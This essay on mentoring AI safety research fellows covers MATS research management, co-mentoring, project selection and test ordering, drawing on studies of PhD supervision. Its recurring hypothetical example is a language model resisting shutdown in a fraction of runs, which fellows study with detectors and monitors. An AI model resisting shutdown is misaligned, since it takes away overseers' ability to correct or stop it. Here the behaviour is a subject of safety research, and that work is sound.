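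The bigger doubt is that the study is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have affected the results. Since 1998, Sweden had required universities to fund new doctoral students from their first day. In the mid-2000s, labor law reforms limited how long students without a finished thesis could stay on in temporary academic jobs, and competition for academic posts was growing. Agné and Mörkenstam point out that these changes came well before 2009, but they can't rule out an effect. Both had also directed the program at different times, and they didn't measure thesis quality.

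The reasons for the reform may be more useful to a fellowship than the estimate. The department wanted to stop first-year students getting contradictory advice from their supervisors and their course teachers. It also wanted them to consider several topics before committing to one supervisor, since changing supervisor or topic later causes long delays. Fellowships that let people choose a project face the same problem with much less time. Fellows at GovAI, an AI governance organization, spend their first two weeks exploring possible projects with input from their supervisor, a research manager and the wider community, according to GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*.

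Group supervision also has drawbacks. Students get comments from people who aren't specialists, some dislike being criticized in front of their peers, and a session may run out of time before it reaches their question. These drawbacks are minor while a fellow is comparing five possible topics, but they grow once progress depends on the details of one method, which is a good time to switch to individual supervision.

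### Postdocs and the growth of skill

The surveys of meeting frequency didn't measure whether students became better researchers, but Feldon, Litson and colleagues did in *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development*. Postdocs, rather than the official supervisors, seemed to make a difference.

The study followed 336 students who began PhDs in the biological sciences at 53 American universities in 2014. Every year for four years, the students submitted a piece of research writing they had done alone, such as a draft paper or dissertation proposal. Two raters, who didn't know who wrote each piece, scored it on 12 skills, including forming testable hypotheses, using appropriate controls and considering other explanations for a result. In their second year, once they had settled into a permanent lab, the students also reported who did what there.

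About 35% of the students improved steadily over the four years. The odds of steady improvement were 4.2 times higher in labs where postdocs took part in lab discussions, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 11.1. Feldon and colleagues describe students in those labs as over four times as likely to improve, but this treats odds as probabilities. If 25% of students improved steadily in labs without postdocs in the discussions, an odds ratio of 4.2 would mean that 58% did in labs with them, which is a little more than double and still a big effect.

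Senior graduate students also seemed to help. When they joined lab discussions, students had 4.5 times the odds of moving up a skill group, or staying in the top one, between the third and fourth years. Only 7% of students, about 20 people, did so, which makes this estimate uncertain.

Neither what the professor did in the lab nor students' reports of mentoring by faculty predicted the growth of students' skills. Professors may still matter, because if almost all of them join lab discussions, a survey can't show what happens when they don't. The professor also hires the postdocs and decides whether there are any discussions to join. Feldon and colleagues tested many combinations of people and activities, so a few of the significant results could be due to chance.

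Their interpretation is more believable because simply having postdocs in the lab made no detectable difference. If well-funded labs just attracted both postdocs and better students, the presence of postdocs should have predicted improvement too.

Feldon and colleagues also interviewed 82 of the students, and about half described a postdoc as a valued mentor or teacher, most often mentioning hands-on instruction and feedback. A postdoc is usually in the room while the student is working, and learned the technique recently enough to remember what was confusing about it. Agné and Mörkenstam make a similar argument for learning from peers, because a senior colleague may find a solution so obvious that they don't notice the student has a problem.

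Most fellowships have no postdocs nearby. The closest substitutes are the mentor's PhD students and colleagues, and fellows who have stayed on from an earlier cohort. One fellow in the winter 2023–24 MATS program was amazed at how much machine learning engineering they had quickly learned from their mentor's collaborator. The mentor should include these people in regular discussions of results.

### None, one or two instructors

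In a national survey in Japan, Shibayama and Kobayashi asked graduates about the two people who had instructed them most in their research. About half (52%) had received instruction at least monthly from one faculty member, 36% from two and 11% from none.

Students with no regular instructor had 26% lower odds of getting their degree on time than students with one. Students with two had 12% higher odds than students with one, but this difference just missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance. Satisfaction followed the same pattern, with a large drop for students with no instructor and a smaller gain for students with two. The number of instructors made no difference to publications. Among graduates of higher-ranked universities who left academia, those with two instructors earned about 280 yen an hour more; the average for the whole sample was about 2,200 yen.

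A program with spare mentor time should therefore first make sure every fellow has one mentor who reliably turns up. A second mentor adds less, although the survey can't show how much of either difference is due to supervision.

Where the second person comes from may also matter. More frequent instruction from faculty at other universities was associated with finishing the degree on time and publishing slightly more, but more instruction from another professor at the same university was associated with neither. This may be because outsiders know things that nobody in the lab does, though promising projects are also more likely to attract outsiders. A fellow who can arrange one hour of outside help should probably ask someone from another organization before asking the mentor's closest colleague.

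In the Japanese survey, instruction from postdocs and senior students improved only satisfaction, which seems to contradict the results of Feldon and colleagues. But the survey counted a postdoc only if they were one of the student's two main instructors, so the postdoc must often have been doing a professor's job. Feldon and colleagues counted postdocs who joined a discussion, usually in addition to the professor. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a better-designed experiment doesn't immediately become a publication. The most plausible reading of both studies is that slightly more senior researchers are useful in addition to a mentor but don't replace one well.

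### Research management at MATS

MATS separates project management from scientific guidance more than most do. It now employs research managers, who check on fellows' progress and obstacles and report to the mentor but don't lead the research. The role grew out of an optional coaching service.

In the summer of 2023, five coaches at MATS helped fellows with planning, productivity, career choices and communication. Of the 60 fellows, 49 booked at least one meeting, but ten fellows used half of the hours. The coaches did not tell mentors what they heard, for good reason. Mentors' opinions affect who can continue in the program, so fellows may hide their problems from them. But this meant mentors learned nothing from the coaches. Two fellows with the same mentor could also have different coaches, so it was easy to miss that they had the same complaint.

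That autumn, MATS tried a different arrangement with Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. A program employee met each of his fellows every week, whether or not they had asked for help. The employee asked how the project was going, what the main bottlenecks were, how much computing power the fellow was using and needed, and whether the fellow had feedback for Perez. The employee condensed the answers into a weekly report. Perez said the reports provided almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins, and wished they had started sooner.

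The questions are ordinary, but the same person asked every fellow each week, so common problems were easy to see. Asking for feedback about the mentor also gave fellows a routine way to say something awkward, though a mentor with only one or two fellows will know who said it. In the next program, one mentor switched from group to individual meetings after a research manager told them the fellows would prefer it.

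MATS made research management its main form of support in the winter of 2023–24, then asked fellows and mentors how much this had been worth to them. The table gives their median answers.

| What MATS asked | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| How much more they accomplished | 10% | 10% |
| Extra productive hours over ten weeks | 10 | 4 |
| Size of grant they would value equally | $1,000 | $3,000 |

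These are people's guesses about a service, collected by the organization that provided it, without a comparison group. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. Ten percent of ten 40-hour weeks is 40 hours, but the median fellow reported gaining only ten hours. Better decisions could explain part of the gap, since they improve a project without adding hours. But MATS considered the two questions functionally similar, so the 10% figure deserves little weight.

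Other answers better explain why the role exists. Every mentor who responded thought they could have provided some of the same help themselves, but 57% said they probably wouldn't have spent the time. Only 7% of fellows thought their mentor would have stepped in and done it better. Some people on both sides were dissatisfied. One experienced researcher who worked alone hadn't needed help staying on track, and 40% of mentors with a research manager thought the manager could use more research experience.

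### How the role has changed

During its April to July 2024 extension, MATS offered research management to every fellow by default. It was more helpful than in the main program, largely because fellows saw less of their mentors. But some junior fellows had never worked with a manager and didn't know what to ask for, and some respondents wanted managers to be more proactive so that nobody would "fall through the cracks". This is a good reason to ask fixed weekly questions, which fellows can answer without knowing what help is available.

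By January 2026, MATS was telling applicants that every fellow works with the research management team (MATS, 2026). According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, research managers met weekly with most fellows and mentors in a program of 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS is offering research management again for summer 2027.

The average gain that fellows report has also grown a little, from 14% in the winter of 2023–24 to 18% in a later estimate. In a recruiting post by MATS, Daniel Filan, a senior research manager, multiplies the gain by about six fellows per manager and gets roughly the output of one additional fellow. He adds that it's plausible but not obvious that the estimates can be taken at face value.

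Six fellows may be a light load. MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2025) describes teams of three or four research managers supporting roughly 20 to 64 fellows, or between five and about 20 each. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, a 2026 post by someone who managed six groups in another fellowship, uses the example of a manager with five groups of three or four fellows. A manager with 20 fellows can ask each one a few questions a week, but will rarely have time to look at anyone's data.

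Research managers' duties vary as much as their workloads. In *What I like about MATS and research management*, a manager in the London office says that the mentor and fellow meet for half an hour a week by default and discuss only the research, while the manager handles everything else, including accountability, career plans, conflicts and sleep. MATS, however, tells applicants to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. A companion post, *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months*, warns that the title "research manager" means different things in different places, citing a former MATS research manager whose job at UK AISI is significantly different. At the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, managers coach fellows and give feedback but leave research directions to mentors and fellows, according to its *Research Manager, AI Safety*.

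A fellow should ask in the first week what the research manager does and what the mentor will hear about. When MATS ended strict confidentiality for its coaches, it planned to share summaries with fellows' consent. It also had a separate community manager for personal problems and conflicts, including those with mentors. A program that combines all these roles to save money will probably hear about fewer problems.

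### Pairs, teams and co-mentors

Other fellows are usually the easiest people to ask for help. In the winter of 2023–24, 38% of MATS fellows named mentorship as the most valuable part of the program, and half of the rest named their peers.

When two fellows share a project, they can check each other's code every day, and the mentor sees results that a second person has already tried to find flaws in. The mentor also has to explain each decision only once. But pairing strangers for three months is risky. In the winter of 2023–24, the interpretability mentor who selects his fellows through a research sprint reduced this risk by having trainees do the sprint in pairs. The pairs he accepted then continued with the same project.

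Two people can also talk each other into a mistake, particularly if they learned the subject from the same tutorials. Joint slides can hide that one fellow is making all the decisions while the other writes the code. The mentor can find out by occasionally asking each of them separately to explain a result or rank the next experiments. The mentor also needs these separate answers to write each fellow a fair reference. Arthur Conmy, another interpretability mentor at MATS, holds his weekly research meeting with the group but fairly often arranges extra calls to check how individual fellows are doing.

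Peers can tell a fellow things about the field that the mentor doesn't know. The MATS fellow whose week revolved around Thursday reviews didn't pursue two good ideas because other fellows mentioned over dinner that someone was already working on them.

The daily status meetings that some fellows hold without their mentor are good for clearing obstacles but less suitable for changing the research question. Three fellows can easily agree on a new direction, spend two days on it and present it to the mentor as settled. It's better if the group can change how it runs the agreed experiments but takes any change of question to the mentor. One person should also send the mentor a short note about any obstacle that has lasted more than two days, because a group of beginners may get used to being stuck.

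A co-mentor is most useful when a project needs two kinds of expertise. Suppose a fellow wants to know whether a model's internal activity shows that it is about to resist shutdown. One mentor may understand the methods for reading that activity, and another may know how to write a test scenario that the model doesn't treat as fiction. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group that hosts MATS fellows, some fellows work with several mentors over the program, though each has one official mentor. A typical fellow spends about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work.

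### When nobody decides

A fellow with two mentors can get less guidance than a fellow with one. In the winter of 2023–24, a MATS fellow had one mentor who wanted them to write code and not think about the larger picture. The fellow got along better with the other mentor, who left the direction open, and ended up feeling mostly alone. This can happen even when both mentors are careful, because each can reasonably assume that the other is setting the direction. Each can also assume that the other is reading the data, so that neither reads it.

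Conflicting advice is at least easier to notice. Suppose one mentor wants to repeat the shutdown experiment on a second model, while the other suspects the scoring is unreliable. The fellow only has time to repeat the experiment or check the scoring, but doesn't want to offend either mentor, so they do half of each. Another fellow might take the question to whichever mentor seems more likely to agree with them. If the mentors comment separately in writing, they may not find out for weeks that they disagree.

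The largest stream at MATS, where mentors often supervise projects together, deals with this by giving each project a primary mentor. The primary mentor is the main decision-maker on key milestones and the fellow's default contact for feedback and advice. Co-mentors join meetings as needed, and some are just as involved as the primary mentor. In the shutdown example, the primary mentor would hear both arguments, decide that the scoring check comes first, and tell the co-mentor. The fellow would then have one plan and wouldn't have to turn down a senior researcher's idea.

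The department in Stockholm used joint supervision so that supervisors would resolve their disagreements together. Agné and Mörkenstam suggest that even a few group sessions a year, with the individual supervisors present, could reduce conflicting advice. Joint meetings work well alongside a primary mentor, because supervisors can raise their disagreements there and the primary mentor can settle them. A twelve-week project probably needs only two, one before the fellow commits to a question and one around the middle.

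The primary mentor should be whoever will actually look at the results. A famous researcher who joins once a month may have better taste than anyone else on the project, but can't make decisions that come up every week. The written agreement should also name a co-mentor who can make decisions when the primary mentor is away or hasn't answered within, say, three working days.

A research manager usually shouldn't make research decisions, but is well placed to notice when nobody has made one. If a fellow says two weeks in a row that their bottleneck is waiting for the same decision, the manager should ask the primary mentor to make it by a particular day.

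## Choosing and testing a project

In an open empirical project, the first decision, which question to work on, often takes the longest. A fellow who is still searching can look just like one who is drifting, since neither has results, but when a fellow is searching, each test rules something out. It helps if the fellow keeps a list of candidate questions and writes next to each the most likely reason it would fail and the easiest way to check. If the list looks the same after a week, the fellow is stuck.

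### Four ways to get a project

MATS tells applicants that fellows typically scope their project with a mentor during the early weeks. But its streams differ widely in who provides the research question, and each arrangement lets the fellow practice a different skill.

| Where the project comes from | What the fellow practices | Main risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mentor assigns it | Designing and running experiments | The fellow never questions a weak idea | A cybersecurity stream sets the direction and leaves the tactics to fellows |
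| The fellow picks from a list | Comparing ideas | The fellow picks by title, or by the mentor's fame | An AI control mentor proposes several projects |
| They shape it together | Turning an interest into a question | The mentor's view wins without either of them noticing | The Alignment Research Center weighs its own goals against the fellow's preferences |
| The fellow proposes it | Finding a question and defending it | The idea is old or too hard, or the mentor knows little about it | Team Shard encourages fellows to pursue their own ideas |

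Assigning a project leaves the most time for experiments, and sometimes the fellow couldn't have thought of the project. For example, the cybersecurity mentors respond to real attacks, so they have data that isn't public, according to MATS. But the fellow learns little about choosing a project, and a beginner may treat the mentor's hunch as fact. A mentor can make that mistake less likely by asking the fellow to spend the first day writing the best case against the project.

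A catalog like SPAR's makes projects easy to compare, but mentors also write their listings to attract applicants. Before choosing, the fellow should ask the mentor which experiment would come first and what result would make them give up on the project, because a mentor who can't answer has only a topic so far.

Mentors and fellows can spend too long shaping a project together, so a deadline is useful. One MATS mentor, who works on the theory of when people can justifiably trust AI, aims to settle the topic by week two. It also helps if the mentor and fellow each write down three candidate questions before they talk, because otherwise the fellow may just react to the mentor's questions.

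Fellows who propose their own project get the most practice in research taste. They will probably start more slowly, since Shibayama found that autonomy lowered students' performance at first and raised it later. Beginners also tend to become convinced of their ideas before they can recognize a bad one. Most fellows at the Alignment Research Center work on several projects, so a mentor could assign the first and let the fellow propose the next.

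### A week of trying out other people's ideas

The largest stream at MATS has the most elaborate process for choosing a project from a list. At the start of the program, Anthropic runs a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations pitch projects they would be excited to work on. Fellows can also pitch projects, and they then have about a week to try projects before submitting their preferences. From week two, each fellow has an assigned project, and whoever pitched it becomes the primary mentor. MATS kept this procedure for autumn 2026, when the main program lasted only ten weeks.

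Nobody can test dozens of ideas in a week, so fellows have to reject most of them from the description alone. In a 2024 interview, Perez, one of the stream's mentors, said he is wary of experiments that take more than a day, because the researcher can't start them in the evening and read the results the next morning. He is more wary of projects that need a month of setup before the first result. He makes exceptions for very good ideas, such as training models on human feedback, which plausibly took many months of work before it produced anything.

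For his own ideas, Perez often spends a day on experiments, writes up what he found and why it might matter, and asks colleagues to comment. He also writes two-page project documents that describe the problem, a possible solution and the experiments. He says the most relevant comment at that stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded completely.

A fellow could use the trial week in the same way, making a shortlist on Monday, spending a day on each of three candidate projects, and writing half a page about each on Friday. This is good practice because the fellow sees the way many experienced researchers justify a project and can check some of their claims immediately.

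The procedure has two weaknesses. Because the mentor comes with the project, a fellow may rank the people instead of the ideas. A good mentor matters a lot, but the fellow should rank mentors and ideas separately before combining the rankings. One-day tests also favor projects that can produce something in a day. A better project that needs two weeks of setup will look bad unless the researcher who pitched it provides data or code that makes a quick first test possible.

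### Testing people and questions together

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and talks about lending fellows his research taste, uses trial projects to choose both his fellows and their questions. For the program that began in January 2026, applicants first spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, then sent him a write-up and a short summary of what they had learned. He offered a long list of suggested problems so that people without an idea could still apply.

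About 32 of them then joined a five-week online program. For the first three weeks they worked part-time, reading, attending talks and doing projects together that lasted a few days. They spent the last two weeks on a full-time research sprint in pairs. About eight people, chosen largely on the quality of their sprint, went on to 12 weeks of in-person research. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, announced the same sequence for the next round, with the five-week program from February 2 to March 6 and the 12 weeks of research from June 1 to August 21.

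Each stage takes more time than the one before, and each follows a look at real work. An applicant who chooses a bad problem loses 12 hours, and a pair loses two weeks. Before the 12-week stage begins, Nanda has seen how the applicants react when an experiment fails, which he couldn't learn from an interview.

The drawback is that about 24 of the 32 don't continue. In the summer 2025 round, though, five of them found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. He also warns applicants that some people find the competition very stressful.

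Competition may also affect which questions people choose, because a pair with two weeks to impress a mentor has a reason to pick one that is certain to produce a tidy graph. Nanda says he prefers a well-analyzed negative result to a poorly supported positive one, which should help if the pairs believe him. A mentor who has already chosen their fellows can avoid the problem by opening the program with a two-week sprint to narrow down the questions, without cutting any fellows.

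### Five weeks of looking

Team Shard, the MATS stream run by Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, spends much longer searching for a project. In early 2026 its fellows explored for about five of their 12 weeks, while most other teams apparently took two weeks at most. The team's goal partly explains the difference. MATS's *Team Shard* says that the stream creates "qualitatively new methods", such as steering vectors, which change a model's behavior by adding a direction to its internal activity. A fellow is unlikely to find an idea for such a method on a list of projects.

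The mentors discuss ideas with the fellows and encourage them to pursue their own. A fellow turns an idea into a small experiment, presents the result at the weekly Thursday review, and decides with the mentors whether to drop, revise or further test the idea. Fellows repeat this until they find a project that excites them. Turner quotes one former fellow who found it easy and low-risk to have lots of ideas and change direction often, and another who learned "how to make progress when everyone in the room is uncertain". These are testimonials on a recruiting page, but they describe skills that an assigned project rarely teaches.

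Whether five weeks of searching is too long depends on what the fellow hopes to find. Suppose a fellow already has an acceptable project and *r* weeks left, and that a project's value grows in proportion to the time spent on it. Let *s* be the chance that one more week of searching turns up a project worth *k* times as much per week. Settling now yields *r* units of value. Searching for another week yields (*r* − 1) × (1 + *s*(*k* − 1)) on average. Searching is better when *s* × (*k* − 1) is greater than 1/(*r* − 1).

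At the start of a 12-week program, another week of searching is worthwhile for a fellow if the chance of finding a project twice as good as the current one is above 9%. The chance has to be above 17% with seven weeks left, and above 33% with four. If a team hopes to find a project five times as good, a chance of about 4% is enough with seven weeks left, so Team Shard's long search can make sense.

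An extension further strengthens the case for searching. MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts it accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied. With seven weeks of the main program and another six months ahead, the 17% falls to about 3%. The calculation overstates the case for searching in one respect, because half a paper is usually worth much less than half of a whole one. A fellow who needs something finished by week 12 should stop searching earlier than the formula suggests.

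### Which test to run first

All three procedures rely on quick tests, and their order matters. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, recommends reducing uncertainty as fast as possible. He used to start with the easiest part of a project, as most people do. Often he finished all the easy parts before an obstacle in the hard part forced him to scrap the whole plan.

Suppose a fellow wants to build a detector that uses a model's internal activity to predict when the model is about to resist shutdown. The project could fail in two ways. The resistance might be an artifact of bad scoring, which the fellow can check by reading transcripts for a day. Or the detector might do no better than asking another model to read the transcript, which takes six days to test. The fellow guesses that the first check has a 40% chance of ending the project and the second a 50% chance.

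If the fellow reads transcripts first, the expected time is 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.6 days, because the detector test is necessary only if the project passes the first test. Starting with the detector takes an expected 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 6.5 days. Reading transcripts first therefore saves about two days on average, and the project's chance of passing both tests is the same in either order (30% if the two risks are independent).

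In general, the fellow can divide each test's chance of ending the project by the days it takes, and start with the test that scores highest. Here the transcript check scores 0.4 per day and the detector test about 0.08. Miranda (2026) teaches students a simpler version, which is to reduce the project's biggest uncertainty first. That is easier to remember, but it ignores how long each test takes, so in this example it could lead the fellow to start with the detector test.

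This calculation assumes that the fellow learns the answer only at the end of a test. If the fellow could learn at any point that the test has failed, Steinhardt uses a failure rate, −ln(1 − *q*)/*t*, where *q* is the chance of failure and *t* is the length of the test. This rate usually gives the same order, but long tests with a high chance of failure move up in the order because the fellow will probably abandon them early.

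A fellow can often save time by splitting up a long test. Suppose a one-day trial of the detector on a small dataset would reveal 30 of the 50 percentage points of risk, without false alarms. Running it after the transcript check and before the full test makes failure less discouraging and reduces the expected time to 1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 6, or about 4.1 days.

Steinhardt sometimes starts with an artificially easy version of the experiment. If the plan is to build a monitor that flags resistance and a second system that corrects it, the fellow can label 100 runs by hand and give those labels to the second system as perfect flags. If the second system still can't correct the resistance, the project won't work however good the monitor is.

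The probabilities are guesses, and Steinhardt only sorts tasks into rough groups. His evidence that the method works is his own experience. He made little progress for over a year, then finished a project every four months on average, though he had also changed other things. The estimates may be most useful to a mentor when the fellow's differ from the mentor's own. If the fellow gives the transcript check a 5% chance of ending the project and the mentor gives it 60%, the reason for the difference is worth discussing.

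### Meeting more often until the project is fixed

While the fellow is still looking for a project, two short meetings a week are probably better than a single long one. If a test takes two days, a fellow with one weekly meeting has to choose most of the next tests alone or wait. With meetings on Tuesday and Friday, the mentor can respond to nearly every result, and the fellow still has enough time between meetings to follow an idea that the mentor didn't suggest.

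The first meeting needs more time because there is a lot to cover. One mentor in the MATS listings strongly prefers several short meetings to a single long one, "except at the start". A reasonable pattern would be 90 minutes on the first day to discuss candidate research questions and doubts, then 25 minutes twice a week until the mentor and researcher agree on a project. After that, they could meet once a week for about 50 minutes, which takes the same amount of the mentor's time.

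After that point the fellow usually knows what to run next. Experiments take longer, and most problems are technical ones that other people can solve. A second weekly meeting would mainly give the mentor another chance to reopen the question. If a result later undermines the project, the mentor and fellow can go back to meeting twice a week until they have a new plan.

No study has compared these schedules. A mentor who can meet only once a week can get some of the benefit of meeting more often by answering one message about the project's direction between meetings.

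### Deciding whether to continue

After three weeks of work, almost any result can look like a reason to carry on. The mentor and fellow can better decide whether to continue if they write down in advance what they will do after each likely result. For example, if a model resists shutdown in 20% of runs and the fellow suspects that contradictory instructions are the cause, they can write down, before testing this, what they will do if the suspicion turns out to be right or wrong.

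| Result by Friday of week 3 | Decision |
|---|---|
| Clearer instructions cut resistance to 10% or less | Continue, and try a second model |
| Resistance falls by less than half | Change, and test whether the scenario reads like fiction |
| With the scoring corrected, the model resists in under 2% of runs | Stop, because there is little left to explain |
| Technical faults prevented a fair test | Extend by three days, once |

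The plan should also say how much data the decision requires. With 300 runs of each version, a drop from 20% to 10% is about three and a half standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 30 runs of each, the same drop would be about one standard error, so the fellow would learn very little.

The line about technical faults is there because a failed test can mislead. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches without knowing how good they are or how hard the problem is. A failure might mean that the idea was bad or that the problem is hard, and in the model the best strategy alternates between new approaches and existing ones. The model doesn't show how many days a fellow should wait, but it is a reason to keep a short note on each abandoned approach and why it failed. Steinhardt similarly argues that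 a failed experiment rules out one way of carrying out an idea, and that the researcher needs to know why it failed before giving up on the other ways.

Perez describes a common trap in which a project never clearly fails but makes progress too slowly and always seems about to work. He finds it easier to leave such a project when he has a better one in mind. He was once paying a company to write test questions for language models, and each round took about a week. Over one weekend he tried having a model write the questions instead, and he ended up with many working tests. He then dropped his other project without much difficulty.

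He had been running two projects at once, which he doesn't recommend to junior researchers. He estimates that a beginner who spends 20 hours a week on a project achieves close to nothing, because reading, meetings and learning the code use up the time. Keeping an alternative as a two-page document takes a fellow less time than running a second project. If the alternative starts to look better than the main project, the fellow can pause the main project, test the alternative for a week and then choose.

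MATS traditionally asks for a research plan midway through the program. That is a convenient time to decide whether to continue a project, but the first such decision should come at the end of week two or three, because by midway a fellow may have spent a month on a question that reading one transcript could have ruled out. Nanda advises people learning on their own to work in sprints of one or two weeks and to switch projects after each sprint unless the project is going really well. Switching is a good default early in a fellowship, but by week eight a new project has only four weeks to produce results, so the default should then be to continue.

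The fellow should write a recommendation before hearing the mentor's. They can depart from the criteria if something unexpected turns up, as long as they write down the reason. "The graph looks promising" shouldn't count as a reason unless they can say what they expect it to lead to.

### Do short programs favor safe problems?

Quick tests and early deadlines make it easier to finish a project, but critics worry that they also make the project less likely to be important. A commenter on Perez's interview objected that he seemed to start from whatever looked quick and easy, while paying attention to what other people were talking about. The commenter argued that such projects would reliably lead to publications but make little difference, because somebody else would probably have done similar work anyway.

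Fellowships give researchers an incentive to choose projects that produce results quickly. Fellows in Anthropic's program have four months and aim to produce a public output such as a paper. MATS scopes its empirical projects to yield a paper, a tool or another concrete output by the end. It also expects fellows to explain why their work reduces risk, not just whether it is publishable, but a good explanation is much easier to produce than a good problem. Perez's one-day rule adds to the pressure. It makes sense for an individual project, but if every mentor applied it, nobody would work on questions that take a month to test, which probably include some of the most important questions in alignment.

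In reply, Perez suggested that he and the critic disagree about what limits progress in alignment. A competent paper on a familiar topic adds little if the field mostly lacks ideas, but it is useful if the field has plenty of ideas and too few people who can turn them into experiments. He also said that starting from whatever seems to work is less suitable for junior researchers unless a mentor can give them a well-motivated direction.

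Another view is that beginners need to finish a bounded project before they can attempt a harder one. Someone who starts with the hardest question gets very little feedback, and if the project fails, they may not know whether the idea or the code was wrong.

This is convincing for a first project, but it depends on what people do next. The University of Tokyo's *A research paper from Prof. Sotaro Shibayama's group* describes a survey of 270 life scientists that compared the time they spent on their first topic with the novelty of their work over the 15 years after their PhD. Novelty was highest among those who spent a moderate amount of time on it. People seem to learn from staying with a topic, but the benefit diminishes and eventually they get stuck. The survey covers years of doctoral and postdoctoral training, so it doesn't show whether 12 weeks is too short, and the result may just reflect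 adventurous people moving on sooner. Still, it supports starting with something manageable and later moving on.

MATS seems to accept part of the objection. In August 2026 it announced a residency of 6 to 24 months, saying that foundational problems often require years of sustained work. The residency gives some people a way to continue, but it doesn't show that finishing a safe project makes them more likely to try a hard one. To find out, a program would have to follow its alumni and assess how difficult their later problems are, which is much harder than counting papers.

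A mentor can choose a bounded part of a hard problem instead of an easy problem. For example, checking whether a detector of shutdown resistance still works on a second model takes a few weeks, and a failure would matter to anyone who hoped to rely on the detector. In the last week or two, the fellow can also write a two-page proposal for a harder question that the project left open, and if they can't think of one, the project was probably not ambitious enough.

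## Supervising conceptual research

Most conceptual projects lack the quick tests that help a fellow choose an empirical one, so whether the fellow pursues an idea depends largely on the mentor's reaction. If they disagree about an idea, the disagreement may last until the program ends, but the fellow will probably give in long before then, because the mentor knows more and will be writing the reference.

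### How far to trust a mentor's judgment

Experts can be poor at predicting which ideas will work, even when an experiment can settle the question. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language-model researchers 45 pairs of ideas from areas they knew well and asked which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance.

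The test was hard because the experts spent an average of nine minutes on each pair and both ideas came from the same published paper, which presumably left out the worst ones. With only 45 pairs, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%.

On average, the experts sided with the majority of their own five-person panel 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if they had tossed coins. In pairs where the more mathematically complex idea had failed, the mathematics often misled them. A mentor reading a fellow's ten pages of definitions and theorems could easily make the same mistake, and would have no benchmark to check against.

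Wen and colleagues trained an AI model on the outcomes of past experiments, and it scored 64% on the same pairs, better than the experts. But such a model can't easily help someone mentoring conceptual research, because there are few recorded outcomes to train on.

Biology has a famous case of experts misjudging an idea. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to fund three projects. The reviewers thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working and urged him to drop it. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. When the NIH renewed his grant in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

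*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tells the story of Capecchi, who ignored his reviewers' advice and proved them wrong with an experiment. The story is weak evidence for ignoring such advice, because people rarely write about scientists who did the same and wasted four years. It also applies less well to conceptual research, since a fellow with an unpopular definition of honesty can't prove reviewers wrong with an experiment.

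Mentors are more reliable on narrower questions. They can find a gap in a proof, or remember that someone tried the same definition five years ago and why it failed. Predicting whether an idea will matter is much harder. "Step three doesn't follow" therefore deserves more deference than "I don't think this leads anywhere," and it helps if the mentor says which kind of judgment they are making.

### Seeing the problem as the mentor does

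Mentors also pass on assumptions about what the alignment problem consists of, which is roughly what Conjecture, an alignment company, calls "ontological commitments". Someone whose first mentor treats alignment as a question about an agent's goals will tend to look for goals in every system, and may not notice questions that don't involve them. A surprising result may eventually expose a bad assumption in an empirical project, but a fellow doing conceptual work may use the assumption to judge every new idea, including ideas that should have cast doubt on it.

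Some mentors are open about how strongly they favor their own framework, so researchers who join them at least know what they are joining. One mentor in the 2026 fellowship run by PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other fields into alignment, told applicants that the mentor's own agenda was the last best chance of solving the technical problem.

Learning a mentor's framework can help a beginner. *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists' Early-Career Performance* covers 11,289 American biomedical scientists. Those whose research overlapped heavily with their advisor's were better at getting early-career funding, apparently because they had absorbed more of the advisor's unwritten knowledge.

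Over a whole career, it seems better for researchers to move partly away from their mentor's topics. In *Exaptation*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared scientists' topics with their mentors', using about half a million mentorship records from chemistry, neuroscience and physics. Scientists who diverged moderately had the highest long-term impact. Most of the top fifth by citations had worked on some of their mentor's topics while also starting new ones, and they were especially active in topics the mentor had given less attention. Scientists who wrote more papers with their mentor tended to have lower impact, and those who worked with the mentor's former collaborators tended to have higher impact. The data cover only scientists with at least 20 papers, so they leave out people whose new direction ended their career early.

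This fits the finding of Wang and Shibayama that a professor's creativity seemed to rub off on students who explored outside the professor's expertise.

A second mentor who sees the problem differently is more of a gamble. In *A genealogical approach to academic success*, Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020) studied 95,502 people with PhDs in mathematics and related fields, measuring success by the number of PhD students each person later supervised. Having several supervisors helped, but people whose supervisors had dissimilar backgrounds were more likely to supervise either many students or none.

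*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* found, more encouragingly, that biomedical researchers tended to be more successful if their graduate and postdoctoral mentors had published on dissimilar subjects. They had these mentors one after the other, which may be easier than trying to satisfy both at once. A new fellow could similarly learn one framework well in the main program, then look for a mentor with a different one during an extension.

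None of these studies can show whether a framework is right. Citations, funding and students all depend on the approval of other scientists, so if most of a field shares a mistaken framework, people who accept it will do well by all these measures.

### Refine

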